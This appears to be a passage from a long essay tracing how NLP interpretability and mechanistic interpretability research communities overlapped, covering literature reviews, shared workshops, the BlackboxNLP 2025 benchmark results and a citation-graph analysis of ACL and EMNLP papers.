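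Bereska and Gavves did respond to Casper. In one section of their review, they urge mechanistic researchers to use established terms instead of "reinventing the wheel", and contrast "superposition" and "polysemanticity" with the older vocabulary of distributed and disentangled representations. In the glossary, they credit Sanjeev Arora's work on word vectors with introducing the idea of polysemanticity to neural networks. They also recommend program synthesis and causal representation learning as sources of methods. Casper had raised program synthesis in 2023, and a reader had raised causal representation learning in the comments. But neither field is part of the NLP analysis tradition, so Bereska and Gavves answered the complaint from within the safety community much more fully than the one from NLP.

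Rai and colleagues take the structure of their history from Olah's 2020 Circuits article, including its three objects of study: features, circuits, and whether both recur across models. They mention probing and attention analysis as a substantial body of earlier work on models' internals.

*Open Problems* describes three threads in the history of interpretability. Researchers in the first built models that were interpretable by design, those in the second asked why a model had made a particular decision, and those in the third asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues identify the third thread with mechanistic interpretability. Their early examples of it are research on image networks, including feature visualisation from 2017. They place probes among its "more recent work", although Adi's probing study came out a year before that visualisation paper. Elsewhere,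 they list Dalvi's NLP research among early attempts to interpret single neurons and use NLP researchers' findings to warn that attention patterns can mislead. They do not mention that these NLP papers came from one research tradition.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the fullest account of the dispute between the communities, but they reverse the order in which the communities formed. They write that mechanistic interpretability began with image models and developed separately on blogs. They write that advanced transformers then drew attention to language models, and that "as a result" an NLP interpretability community formed, largely unaware of the mechanistic research.

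NLP researchers were studying the internals of language models before mechanistic interpretability researchers were. Adi's main results concerned LSTMs, which transformers later replaced. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in November 2018, weeks after Google released BERT. That was 16 months before the first Circuits article and three years before Anthropic's researchers applied circuit analysis to language models. The statement in the same section of the Wrocław review that probing existed "long before MI" contradicts the review's own chronology.

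When mechanistic researchers began publishing on language models, NLP researchers already had a workshop, a tutorial and a conference track on the subject. The mistake about timing makes the complaint look less justified, because some duplication would be nobody's fault if the two groups had started studying transformers at about the same time.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also write that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. Belinkov and Glass had described a different aim, to learn how networks capture linguistic concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that the clash led to a productive dialogue and encouraged both sides to integrate their methods. They give no source or example for this, so the claim adds little to the evidence that the separation narrowed.

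They acknowledge a related problem with their literature search, which misses relevant papers that don't use the label "mechanistic interpretability". Their Web of Science search for that label together with "machine learning" found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". None of the ten works on the checklist has "mechanistic" in its title.

### What the reviews teach about probes

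The citations matter most where they would change how a reader runs an experiment. Bereska and Gavves explain the old worry that a probe's score may reflect what the probe learned instead of what the model represents. They suggest that the worry could be resolved by the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models store features as directions in their activations. If so, a linear probe should find any feature that is there, and failing to find one suggests that the model doesn't represent it directly.

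The Othello network, which tracks the pieces of the player about to move rather than the black ones, is a good test of this reasoning, because a linear probe for black pieces failed. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A piece is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe that has only m and t to work with computes

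score = am + bt + c

and needs a positive score for black pieces and a negative one for white pieces. The piece is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and the scores for those two cases add up to 2c. The scores for the two white cases also add up to 2c. Since 2c can't be both positive and negative, no choice of a, b and c works. The probe's failure correctly shows that "black" is not one of the network's own features, but a researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the network had no record of the board.

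A successful linear probe is harder to interpret, and the hypothesis does less to prevent mistakes here. With activations of 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,001 points unless the points are arranged in an unusual way. It could therefore memorise an arbitrary label for each of 1,000 words, then seem accurate on new sentences containing the same words. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to detect this. The Amsterdam review doesn't mention these tasks, although it cites a later alternative by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov. It does warn that probes show what information a model encodes but not how the model uses it.

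Sharkey and colleagues state two of the standard cautions about probes in their section headings: probes need carefully chosen data, and they detect correlations instead of causal variables. NLP researchers, including Elazar's team in *Amnesic Probing*, had worked on the second problem for years.

### The author list of *Open Problems*

*Open Problems* has 29 authors, of whom six worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. One of the Anthropic authors had done the work before joining. The others included Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, David Bau and Eric Todd of Northeastern University, and Atticus Geiger, then at a research group called Pr(AI)²R. Stephen Casper and Lee Sharkey were also authors. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, had also co-written the sparse autoencoder paper that a forum reader criticised in 2023 for its lack of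 background.

This is strong evidence of contact between the communities, but it is much harder to tell whether the contact affected the citations. The introduction cites recent research by Geva, Geiger and Todd, the causal survey that Bau and Todd had helped write, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. The opening sections also cite two works on the checklist, Dalvi's study of neurons and Belinkov's review of probing, but Bereska and Gavves had cited both without any NLP co-authors. The academics' presence is therefore easier to see in the citations of their own recent papers than in those of older NLP research.

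The choice of academics may explain this. Geiger is the only one of the 29 who wrote any of the ten works on the checklist, and that paper dates from 2020. Geva's studies of feedforward layers came later, and much of Bau's earlier research was on image networks. None of them wrote the checklist's probing and attention studies from 2016 to 2019.

The way the group worked also limits what we can infer from the author list. Apollo Research combined the authors' views into one text on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, and the review states that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual author's views. Geiger or Geva may have suggested older papers that the writers left out, or may never have looked at that part of the text. We would need drafts from before and after their comments to know which happened.

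The review has probably had some influence on the labs. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* recommended a recent review of open problems, very likely this one, since Jack Lindsey was an author of both papers. The review's history of the field starts with image models.

### Reviews from 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a later and much longer history, and its 27 authors include several of the original NLP researchers. Among the 27 are Naomi Saphra, Yanai Elazar, Geva and Dalvi's co-author Hassan Sajjad, as well as Ziyu Yao, who had worked on the guide for beginners, and Stella Biderman, who had worked on *Open Problems*. One senior adviser was Yoshua Bengio, whose work on "entangled" representations Casper had cited as a precedent.

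Barez and colleagues go back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain networks could represent. They also describe research from 1991 in which Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network on sentences, reduced its internal activations to a few dimensions, and followed how they moved from word to word. They then cover studies from 2014 to 2016, in which researchers visualised what image networks had learned and inspected single neurons in recurrent networks. Before reaching the Circuits articles, they also discuss probing, which they say was most productive between 2016 and 2019, BERTology, and the debate over attention. They treat much of the older work as part of mechanistic interpretability's history even though it predates the name, and say that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term.

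The review also covers probing in detail, with seven subsections that include one on control tasks and another on amnesic probing. However, an earlier chapter puts probing under a separate heading from "Mechanistic Interpretability Methods", so even this team didn't place it wholly inside the field.

The history by Barez's team is the best evidence among these reviews that a mixed group of authors can change which earlier work a review covers. Elazar and Sajjad had written some of the neglected papers, and Saphra had documented the neglect. The organisers may also have planned a broad history first and then invited people who could write it.

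Some reviewers now treat the older methods as ordinary parts of the field without discussing where they came from. One example is *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include NLP academics such as Hinrich Schütze and Sophia Ananiadou. Probing is one of their six ways to locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Another is a group of methods based on gradients, as were many of the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to get away from. Zhang and colleagues contrast mechanistic interpretability only with the study of behaviour, and they cite Voita's pruning study and Anthropic's research together as sources on attention heads.

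Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, instead describe the field's history as a series of stages. In their account, researchers first used saliency maps, then probes, then attention visualizations, and mechanistic interpretability emerged in response to the limits of all three. One limit they name is that a probe can detect information without showing how the model uses it. But Vig's team and Elazar's team had both tackled that problem within NLP by 2021, so responding to it did not require a new field. The review also generally includes only work from 2018 onwards, with exceptions for foundational papers, so Adi's study falls outside its usual range.

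*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) is a review for linguists, mechanistic researchers and NLP researchers. It uses subject-verb agreement, also an example in both 2024 surveys, to show how the methods fit together. It treats them as steps in building evidence, from a model's preference for "The keys are" to a test of whether a pathway inside the model still works with new words and with misleading nouns between the subject and verb. A strong claim must also rule out the simpler explanation that the model has merely seen the phrase often.

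The older literature appears mainly in an appendix, which describes early studies of recurrent networks and transformers as a basis for mechanistic interpretability. A table of representative mechanistic papers also lists Belinkov's review of probing and Giulianelli's study from the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Any citation count that used this table for its labels would classify both as mechanistic research.

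This review needs some care as a guide to methods. One table lists dependence on the quality of an initial dictionary and poor performance on distant languages as weaknesses of the logit lens. Those are weaknesses of techniques that match word vectors between two languages, and they don't apply to the method that the main text describes.

### Checklist results

The table shows which of the ten works each review cites. The count for Bereska and Gavves covers their complete reference list. The other counts are minimums because they cover only the opening sections or, for the linguistic survey, the main text and its tables. Two reviews, one by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka and the other by Sawant and Krejčí, have no score.

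| Review | Works cited | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | 4 of 10 | Dalvi, Vig, Elazar, Belinkov |
| Rai and colleagues | At least 1 | Belinkov |
| Sharkey and colleagues | At least 2 | Dalvi, Belinkov |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least 1 | Voita |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* | At least 1 | Belinkov |
| Barez and colleagues | At least 4 | Adi, Clark, Dalvi, Belinkov |

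The minimum counts are not enough to rank most of these reviews, and a low minimum is not evidence that a review neglected earlier work. However, the opening history by Barez and colleagues alone cites as many of the ten works as the entire Amsterdam review. It also cites Adi and Clark, who represent early probing and BERTology and are missing from the Amsterdam review.

The Amsterdam review scores four, the same as the causal survey, which Belinkov co-wrote. Both cite three of the same works, but the causal survey's fourth is Hewitt and Liang, while the Amsterdam review's is Dalvi. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a review by two researchers outside the NLP tradition from one co-written by a leading critic of the missing citations. The difference in the fourth work matters more in practice, because only the causal survey would lead a reader to the control tasks.

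## Shared workshops and publication venues

A jointly written paper like *Open Problems* involves a few dozen people, most of them established researchers. Workshops can reach many more, including the students who will write many of the later papers. In 2023 the two communities mostly held separate workshops.

### The BlackboxNLP panel of December 2023

That year Yonatan Belinkov publicly rejected the idea that NLP researchers weren't interested in mechanistic work. In a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Belinkov pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and asked mechanistic researchers to submit papers there and to the main NLP conferences. Belinkov thought shared conferences would help the field grow despite disagreements about methods. The workshop's organisers, including Belinkov, also invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel.

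The sixth BlackboxNLP workshop met in Singapore on 7 December 2023. According to the *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023), the organisers received 66 submissions, ten fewer than the first workshop received in 2018, and accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts. They already listed mechanistic interpretability among their topics, and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL gave an invited talk called "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning".

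The panellists discussed the divide. By then, mechanistic researchers were deliberately trying to publish at general machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda conceded this effort had not extended to the NLP venues that specialise in interpretability.

Nanda was a partial exception because he had co-written a paper in that day's programme, a study of the Othello network with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. It was one of the few papers presented as a talk. Its main tool was the linear probe, so it fitted easily into a workshop that had discussed probing since 2018.

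Until 2024, ACL protected anonymous review by barring authors from posting preprints under their names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was a burden for researchers used to posting results on a forum as soon as they were ready, and it may have kept some of them from submitting.

The rule explains their absence from the main ACL conferences better than their absence from BlackboxNLP. In an earlier call for papers, probably written while the rule was in force, the BlackboxNLP organisers accepted preprints regardless of posting date.

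### The ICML and New England workshops of 2024

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference took place at ICML on 27 July 2024. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Barez, Chan and colleagues described the subject as reverse-engineering trained networks to understand their algorithms and internal structure. The organisers were Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Mor Geva, Kayo Yin, Nanda and Max Tegmark. Geva and Yin had both published NLP research that Ferrando's primer uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list Atticus Geiger as an organiser in their references, but he is not on the conference's page as one.

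David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks, and Chris Olah spoke remotely. The accepted papers included one on sparse autoencoders, co-written by Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, and one by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov on finding circuits. Belinkov's paper appeared at this mechanistic interpretability workshop seven months after he had asked mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues.

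The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshops also began in 2024. Bau and Tegmark organised them with Koyena Pal, Kenneth Li, Eric Michaud and Jannik Brinkmann. Brinkmann had helped write the causal survey and a poster about circuits for the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite NEMI and the ICML workshop as meetings that often invited established NLP researchers to speak.

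They also cite the ICML workshop as evidence that mechanistic researchers preferred creating new workshops to joining existing ones. The two observations are compatible, because a new workshop can invite several NLP speakers and still give its own community less reason to attend BlackboxNLP.

### Safety researchers' papers at BlackboxNLP

The next BlackboxNLP workshop met in Miami in November 2024. *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) includes the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe and *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google DeepMind's set of sparse autoencoders. In another paper there, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy found that attribution patching, the fast approximation Nanda had described in 2023, was better at finding circuits than an automated method Conmy had helped develop. Sharkey and colleagues list Conmy at Google DeepMind.

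The eighth workshop, held in Suzhou on 9 November 2025, received 99 submissions, 50% more than in 2023. The organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 abstracts and three reports on a shared task (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Two of the full papers mention sparse autoencoders in their titles, whereas no title in the 2023 programme does. Most of the authors were not from the safety labs, so the change probably came more from NLP researchers adopting these methods than from mechanistic researchers bringing them to the workshop.

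One of the 2025 papers brought a lab's method to the NLP workshop. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic had both worked on *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to graph how features affect one another. With Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, they presented a software library for finding such circuits, and the organisers gave it a talk as well as a poster. The method got there partly through Hanna, the first author, who had already co-written a paper on gender bias for the 2023 workshop.

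Stephen Casper, who had accused safety researchers of renaming other people's ideas, also had a paper in the 2025 programme. His paper was about which features of a prompt help bypass a model's safeguards.

Library and autoencoder releases like these can affect later research more than an ordinary paper does, because other people can run them. A lab would also want NLP researchers to adopt them. Presenting them at BlackboxNLP is good evidence that the labs valued the audience, but weaker evidence that they were reading its older papers.

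### A benchmark for both communities' methods

Panellists can agree to read each other's work without changing how they do their own. In a shared task, however, everyone runs their methods on the same data, and the organisers report all results against the same baselines. Anyone who enters a new method without knowing about a stronger older one will see the older one rank higher.

The BlackboxNLP organisers based their 2025 shared task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Aaron Mueller, Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and others introduced the benchmark in *MIB* (2025), arguing that researchers often compared new methods with old ones using improvised tests whose results might not generalise. The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular concept.

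*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's rules and results. The four models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark used a model on a task only if the model answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. Entrants could develop their methods on public data, but the organisers ran the final circuit tests on private examples.

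#### Finding circuits

The first track treats a network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges carry information between them. A method scores each edge by importance, and the organisers keep the highest-scoring edges, up to a set limit, as the circuit. They then run the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its value from an altered input.

A typical input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Let m be the strength of the model's preference for "Mary" over the answer that would be correct for the altered input. The circuit's faithfulness is

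f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every component has its value from the altered input. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 and the empty circuit prefers the other name by 4, so that m is −4. If a circuit with 1% of the edges prefers "Mary" by 2, its faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The formula has the same form as the one in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing.

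The organisers repeat this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and summarise the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

The measures differ because a circuit can outperform the full model. If a circuit leaves out heads that favour the wrong name, m might rise to 6 and faithfulness to 1.25. CPR rewards the extra 0.25, while CMD penalises it. CPR is therefore the better choice for finding a small part of the network that performs well, and CMD for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

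The baselines came from both communities. The simplest applied attribution patching to edges, and Arad and colleagues credit it to Nanda and to the BlackboxNLP paper by Syed's team. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had presented a stronger version, EAP-IG, at the ICML workshop. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017. The method averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which helps when the gradient at a single point is misleadingly small. On the sentences about Mary and John, EAP-IG raised the CPR for Gemma 2 from 1.29 to 3.20.

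Three teams entered this track. Philipp Mondorf's team combined existing methods, and its best entry averaged the scores of three versions of edge attribution patching with those of a slower pruning method. Yaniv Nikankin's team noticed that some edges helped on certain examples and hurt on others. The team repeatedly resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Nicolò Brunello's team scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges.

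The table gives results for the sentences about Mary and John on two of the models.

| Method | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen 2.5, CMD | GPT-2, CPR | Qwen 2.5, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Mondorf's combination | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Nikankin's edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Brunello's paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

These figures can't all describe the same circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means the curve lies well above 1, which would give a CMD of at least 1.43. Mondorf's method must have selected different circuits for the two measures, so it is risky to call either selection simply "the circuit" for the task.

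Brunello's results illustrate what a shared task adds. On GPT-2, the model in many of the best-known circuit studies, scoring paths worked about as well as anything else. On Qwen 2.5, it did only somewhat better than choosing edges at random, which gives a CMD of 0.72. A paper that tested only GPT-2 would have made the method look much stronger. BlackboxNLP (2025) required teams to test Qwen as well to qualify for the final ranking.

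Nikankin's method also did badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, where it had a CMD of 0.45, against 0.14 for the EAP-IG baseline in the table. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best. They did not compare running times, so the gains from combining several methods may have required a lot of computation.

#### Finding concepts

In the second track, entrants must find the part of an activation that holds a given variable, such as a city's continent. A method first converts the activation vector h into a new set of features with an invertible function F, then identifies which features hold the variable.

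The organisers test the answer with the kind of swap that Geiger's group had developed. They run the model on "Paris is on the continent of" and on a similar sentence about another city, such as Tokyo. They copy the selected features from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, convert the result back with the inverse of F, and let the model finish. If the features hold the continent and nothing else, the model should now answer "Asia", but should still answer "France" when asked which country Paris is in. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the expected effect. Arad and colleagues cite two 2020 papers for this test, one by Vig's team and one by Geiger's, and both are on the ten-work checklist.

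The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search, in which F is a learned rotation of the vector. One team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered two extensions of it. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The other puts a small network in front of that step during training:

x̂ = tanh(W_d GeLU(W_u x))

where x is the vector of features, W_u and W_d are learned matrices, and GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The next table shows the average scores for Llama 3.1 on facts about cities.

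| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Select sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Select neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| The same with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| The same with tanh and a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse than neurons (here, individual dimensions of the activation vector). In AxBench, simple methods also beat autoencoders at finding known concepts. As with probes, the comparison favours alignment search because the researcher fits the rotation to the variable in question.

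Arad and colleagues were cautious about the two winning entries because Denis Sutter and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible F can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. Arad and colleagues compared this to the old problem of probes that memorise their labels, cited Belinkov's review of probing, and called for more controls. An obvious control would be to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by testing how well the method finds an arbitrary variable.

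Comparing the two entries is mildly reassuring on this point. The small network gives the method more capacity to invent a variable, but on these facts the method performed no better with it than with tanh alone.

### Who entered the shared task

None of the four teams came from a safety lab, although the task in principle required researchers from both communities to compete on equal terms. Eight of the nine people on Hirlimann's team had also worked on Mondorf's entry. Nikankin's team included two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Belinkov. Brunello's was the only entry without such ties to another team or the organisers.

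The task was therefore a thorough test of methods from both communities, carried out almost entirely by NLP researchers. It is still good evidence that researchers used methods from both, because Mondorf's and Nikankin's teams built directly on attribution patching and the test itself came from causal research in NLP. It is much weaker evidence that anyone in the mechanistic interpretability community changed how they worked. The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, so later entries could come from a wider group.

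Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder that has made large grants for mechanistic interpretability, helped fund the project that Arad and colleagues describe. Google and the European Union also funded it.

### Whether the new workshops kept people apart

A sceptic could say that each community ended the period with its own successful workshop and little need for the other's. The second mechanistic interpretability workshop, held at NeurIPS in December 2025, attracted more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third one at ICML in 2026. The first BlackboxNLP workshop had drawn a similar number of sign-ups in 2018. In 2025, mechanistic researchers could find a large, interested audience without going to an NLP conference.

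The two groups of organisers overlapped, however. NeurIPS (2025) lists Wiegreffe and Geiger among the organisers of the mechanistic workshop, alongside Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had complained in the slides for their Miami talk that mechanistic researchers rarely attended NLP meetings. Iván Arcuschin Moreno, who helped propose the 2026 workshop, was also an author of the benchmark behind the shared task.

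The mechanistic workshops also became easier for NLP researchers to enter. In 2024 the organisers defined the subject as reverse-engineering, but Nanda's call for papers for the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS invited any work that improved "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". Adi's 2016 probing study would have qualified under this definition.

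Other new meetings are harder to assign to either community. Wiegreffe and John Hewitt, who devised the control tasks for probes with Percy Liang, gave invited talks at the Interplay Workshop in October 2025. In his talk's title, listed in the workshop's *Schedule*, Hewitt describes the workshop's subject as "alignment research with a big bet". ICML's programme for a workshop in July 2025 lists a contributed talk on using activation probes to detect high-stakes conversations.

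The workshops may have had largely separate audiences, and their programmes don't prove otherwise. The same few people, including Geiger, Wiegreffe, Bau, Hanna and Belinkov, account for many of the links between the meetings. A list of organisers doesn't show whether the other several hundred people at NeurIPS had ever been to BlackboxNLP. However, submissions to BlackboxNLP rose by half between 2023 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the newer workshops drew interpretability researchers away from it.

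### Shared standards in 2026

By 2026, researchers at NLP venues were asking how far to trust the results of either community. The organisers of the ninth BlackboxNLP workshop, in Budapest that October, added a special track for papers that try to reproduce earlier findings. In their *Call for Papers* (2026), they warned that popular methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They asked for controls, including random baselines, and for tests on other models and datasets. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had raised the same concern about probes at the first workshop in 2018, and the organisers extended it to sparse autoencoders and causal methods.

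The reading list for the BlackboxNLP (2026) reproducibility challenge includes two LessWrong posts alongside academic papers. In one, Wes Gurnee reports that the errors sparse autoencoders make when rebuilding activations are abnormal. In the other, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe practical problems with a newer tool. Three years earlier, NLP researchers had complained that forum authors ignored their papers. The organisers of this NLP workshop treated forum posts as research worth checking, though the list has only seven entries.

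Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) made a related proposal to the mechanistic interpretability community in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which appeared at ACL's main conference in July 2026. Their co-authors included Barez, who had helped organise the ICML workshop two years before. As an example of the problem, they described two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare.

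Lan and colleagues wanted a public platform where researchers could post criticisms, failed replications and partial results at any time, in addition to normal peer review. Experts would turn the practices that worked into guidelines, and another system would record which earlier claims each new argument depends on. Forums already do something similar to part of this. For example, a commenter connected Redwood Research's causal scrubbing with Geiger's work. A record of dependencies could make such a connection easier to find if someone who knew the older work added it.

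## The citation graph of ACL and EMNLP papers, 2018 to 2023

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analysed the citations of 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people who work in NLP. This sample is much larger than that of reference lists and workshop programmes, which cover a few dozen papers and a small circle of organisers. The study appeared online in June 2024 and at EMNLP in Miami that November.

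Mosbach's team was answering a different complaint from Belinkov's. Critics had said, in two of the reviews described earlier and elsewhere, that interpretability research seldom gives anyone a reason to build models differently. The team therefore asked whether the rest of NLP uses interpretability research, not whether the two interpretability communities use each other's work. Mor Geva, who helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop, was one of the five authors, and Belinkov and Yanai Elazar commented on the survey.

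### Building and labelling the graph

A citation graph treats each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points. The team started with 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023. For each one, they used Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, to retrieve the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. This produced 374,857 references and 469,580 citations. The graph has 786,376 links, fewer than the two lists combined, because a citation from one ACL or EMNLP paper to another appears in both lists but counts as one link. The difference is 58,061 citations, or about 7% of the graph's links.

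The graph includes a citation only if at least one of the two papers appeared at ACL or EMNLP. For example, Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on patching cites the gender bias study by Vig's team, which appeared at NeurIPS. The graph leaves out that citation even if it contains both papers.

Mosbach and colleagues identified each paper's subject by the track its authors chose when submitting it. Both conferences have had an interpretability track since 2020. The team gathered track lists from conference schedules, code repositories and programme chairs, then merged the changing track names into 27 categories. Of the roughly 7,000 papers with a category, 477 were in interpretability and analysis, the sixth-largest category.

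They trained a classifier on titles and abstracts to assign each paper without an official track to one of 11 tracks or to "Other". They included papers from BlackboxNLP as extra training examples of interpretability. The classifier's F1 score was 0.61. F1 combines precision, the share of papers assigned to a track that belong there, with recall, the share of papers belonging to a track that are assigned to it. The score is mediocre, but many papers fit more than one track. For example, a study of gender bias in translation models could go under ethics, translation or interpretability.

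The authors checked the interpretability label in two further ways. Survey respondents had named 105 interpretability papers that were not in the training data, and the classifier labelled 82 of them (78.1%) correctly. Two of the authors also read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers and agreed with the classifier on 488 (87.8%).

That higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the appendix also gives a precision of 1.0 and a recall of only 0.42 for the same papers. The classifier made 68 mistakes. If its precision was perfect, all 68 were interpretability papers that it missed, and a recall of 0.42 means that it found about 50 others. But the appendix says that 506 of the 556 papers were not about interpretability, which leaves only 50 that were. Either the 506 is a count of the labels from before the papers were read, or the appendix has precision and recall swapped.

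A classifier that misses some interpretability papers exaggerates how much outsiders cite interpretability research. When one interpretability paper cites another and the classifier labels the citing paper "machine learning", the citation is counted as interest from outside the field. Mosbach and colleagues argue that missing some interpretability papers makes their positive results conservative, but this isn't true of results that count citations from outside the field.

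To address the classifier's faults, the authors repeated the count using only papers with official tracks. Those papers contained 2,283 citations to interpretability work, of which 846 (37.1%) came from within the interpretability track. The finding that most citations come from other tracks therefore does not depend on the classifier.

### Popularity and position in the network

The two conferences published 90 interpretability papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, an increase of 78%. No other track that existed throughout those years grew as fast. But the 2023 figure includes an EMNLP track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", so part of the growth may come from papers mainly about language modelling.

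The study defines interpretability research broadly, as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or what happens inside them. The influential papers it discusses include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets that measure stereotypes in language models and can be used without examining activations.

To compare how often different tracks are cited, the team used the Citation Success Index. Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, devised it for journals, and Chacon, Silva and Amancio (2020), in *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals*, applied it to subfields of physics. The index is the chance that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B, with ties counting as half a win:

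S = Σ over c of [P_A(more than c) + ½ P_A(exactly c)] × P_B(exactly c)

Here c is a number of citations and each P is the fraction of a group's papers with that many. Suppose group A has papers with 10, 5 and 3 citations, and group B has papers with 200, 3 and 1. Of the nine pairings, A's paper has more citations in five, the same number in one and fewer in three. A tie counts as half, so A's index is 5.5/9, or 61%. Group B averages 68 citations and group A averages 6, but B's average depends almost entirely on the paper with 200.

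Real journals can be just as lopsided. Milojević and colleagues found that *Acta Crystallographica Section A* had one of the highest impact factors (roughly, average citations per recent paper) of any journal in 2010 because a single article on software received 6,890 citations that year. A random paper from the journal had only a 5% chance of being cited more than a random paper from *Nature*.

For papers published in 2023, interpretability scored 57.1% against machine translation. This is a small advantage, close to the 56% that *Nature* scores against *Science*. A journal with twice another's impact factor typically scores about 70%. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. These papers had been out for about a year at most, so the comparison measures early attention.

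A high index doesn't show who is doing the citing. For that, the team looked at where interpretability papers sit in the graph, using betweenness centrality. For a paper k, this is

B(k) = Σ over pairs i, j of (shortest paths from i to j that pass through k) / (all shortest paths from i to j)

Suppose a paper on translation and another on question answering don't cite each other but both cite the same probing study. If no other paper links them as directly, the probing study scores 1 for that pair. If both also cite the same dataset paper, each of the two cited papers scores ½. A paper's scores are added up over all pairs and usually divided by the number of pairs, so the results are tiny in a large graph, which has billions of pairs. The median score for interpretability papers since 2020 was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median for papers on large language models, 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

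The paper takes this as a sign that interpretability links different parts of NLP, an idea it draws from Leydesdorff (2009). That article, *"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals*, warns that a large journal lies on many shortest paths simply because it has many links. It found that the measure indicated interdisciplinarity only within a journal's own neighbourhood of the network, and only after an adjustment for size. In one such neighbourhood, the specialised *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* scored 1% before the adjustment, below the much larger *American Sociological Review* at 3%, and 11% after it, the second-highest score.

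Mosbach and colleagues checked whether their centrality scores merely reflected popularity. A paper's centrality correlated with its citation count at 0.328, lower than the 0.509 that Leydesdorff found for journals. This is somewhat reassuring, although papers and journals aren't directly comparable. Mosbach and colleagues don't report whether interpretability would still rank second after adjusting for citation counts.

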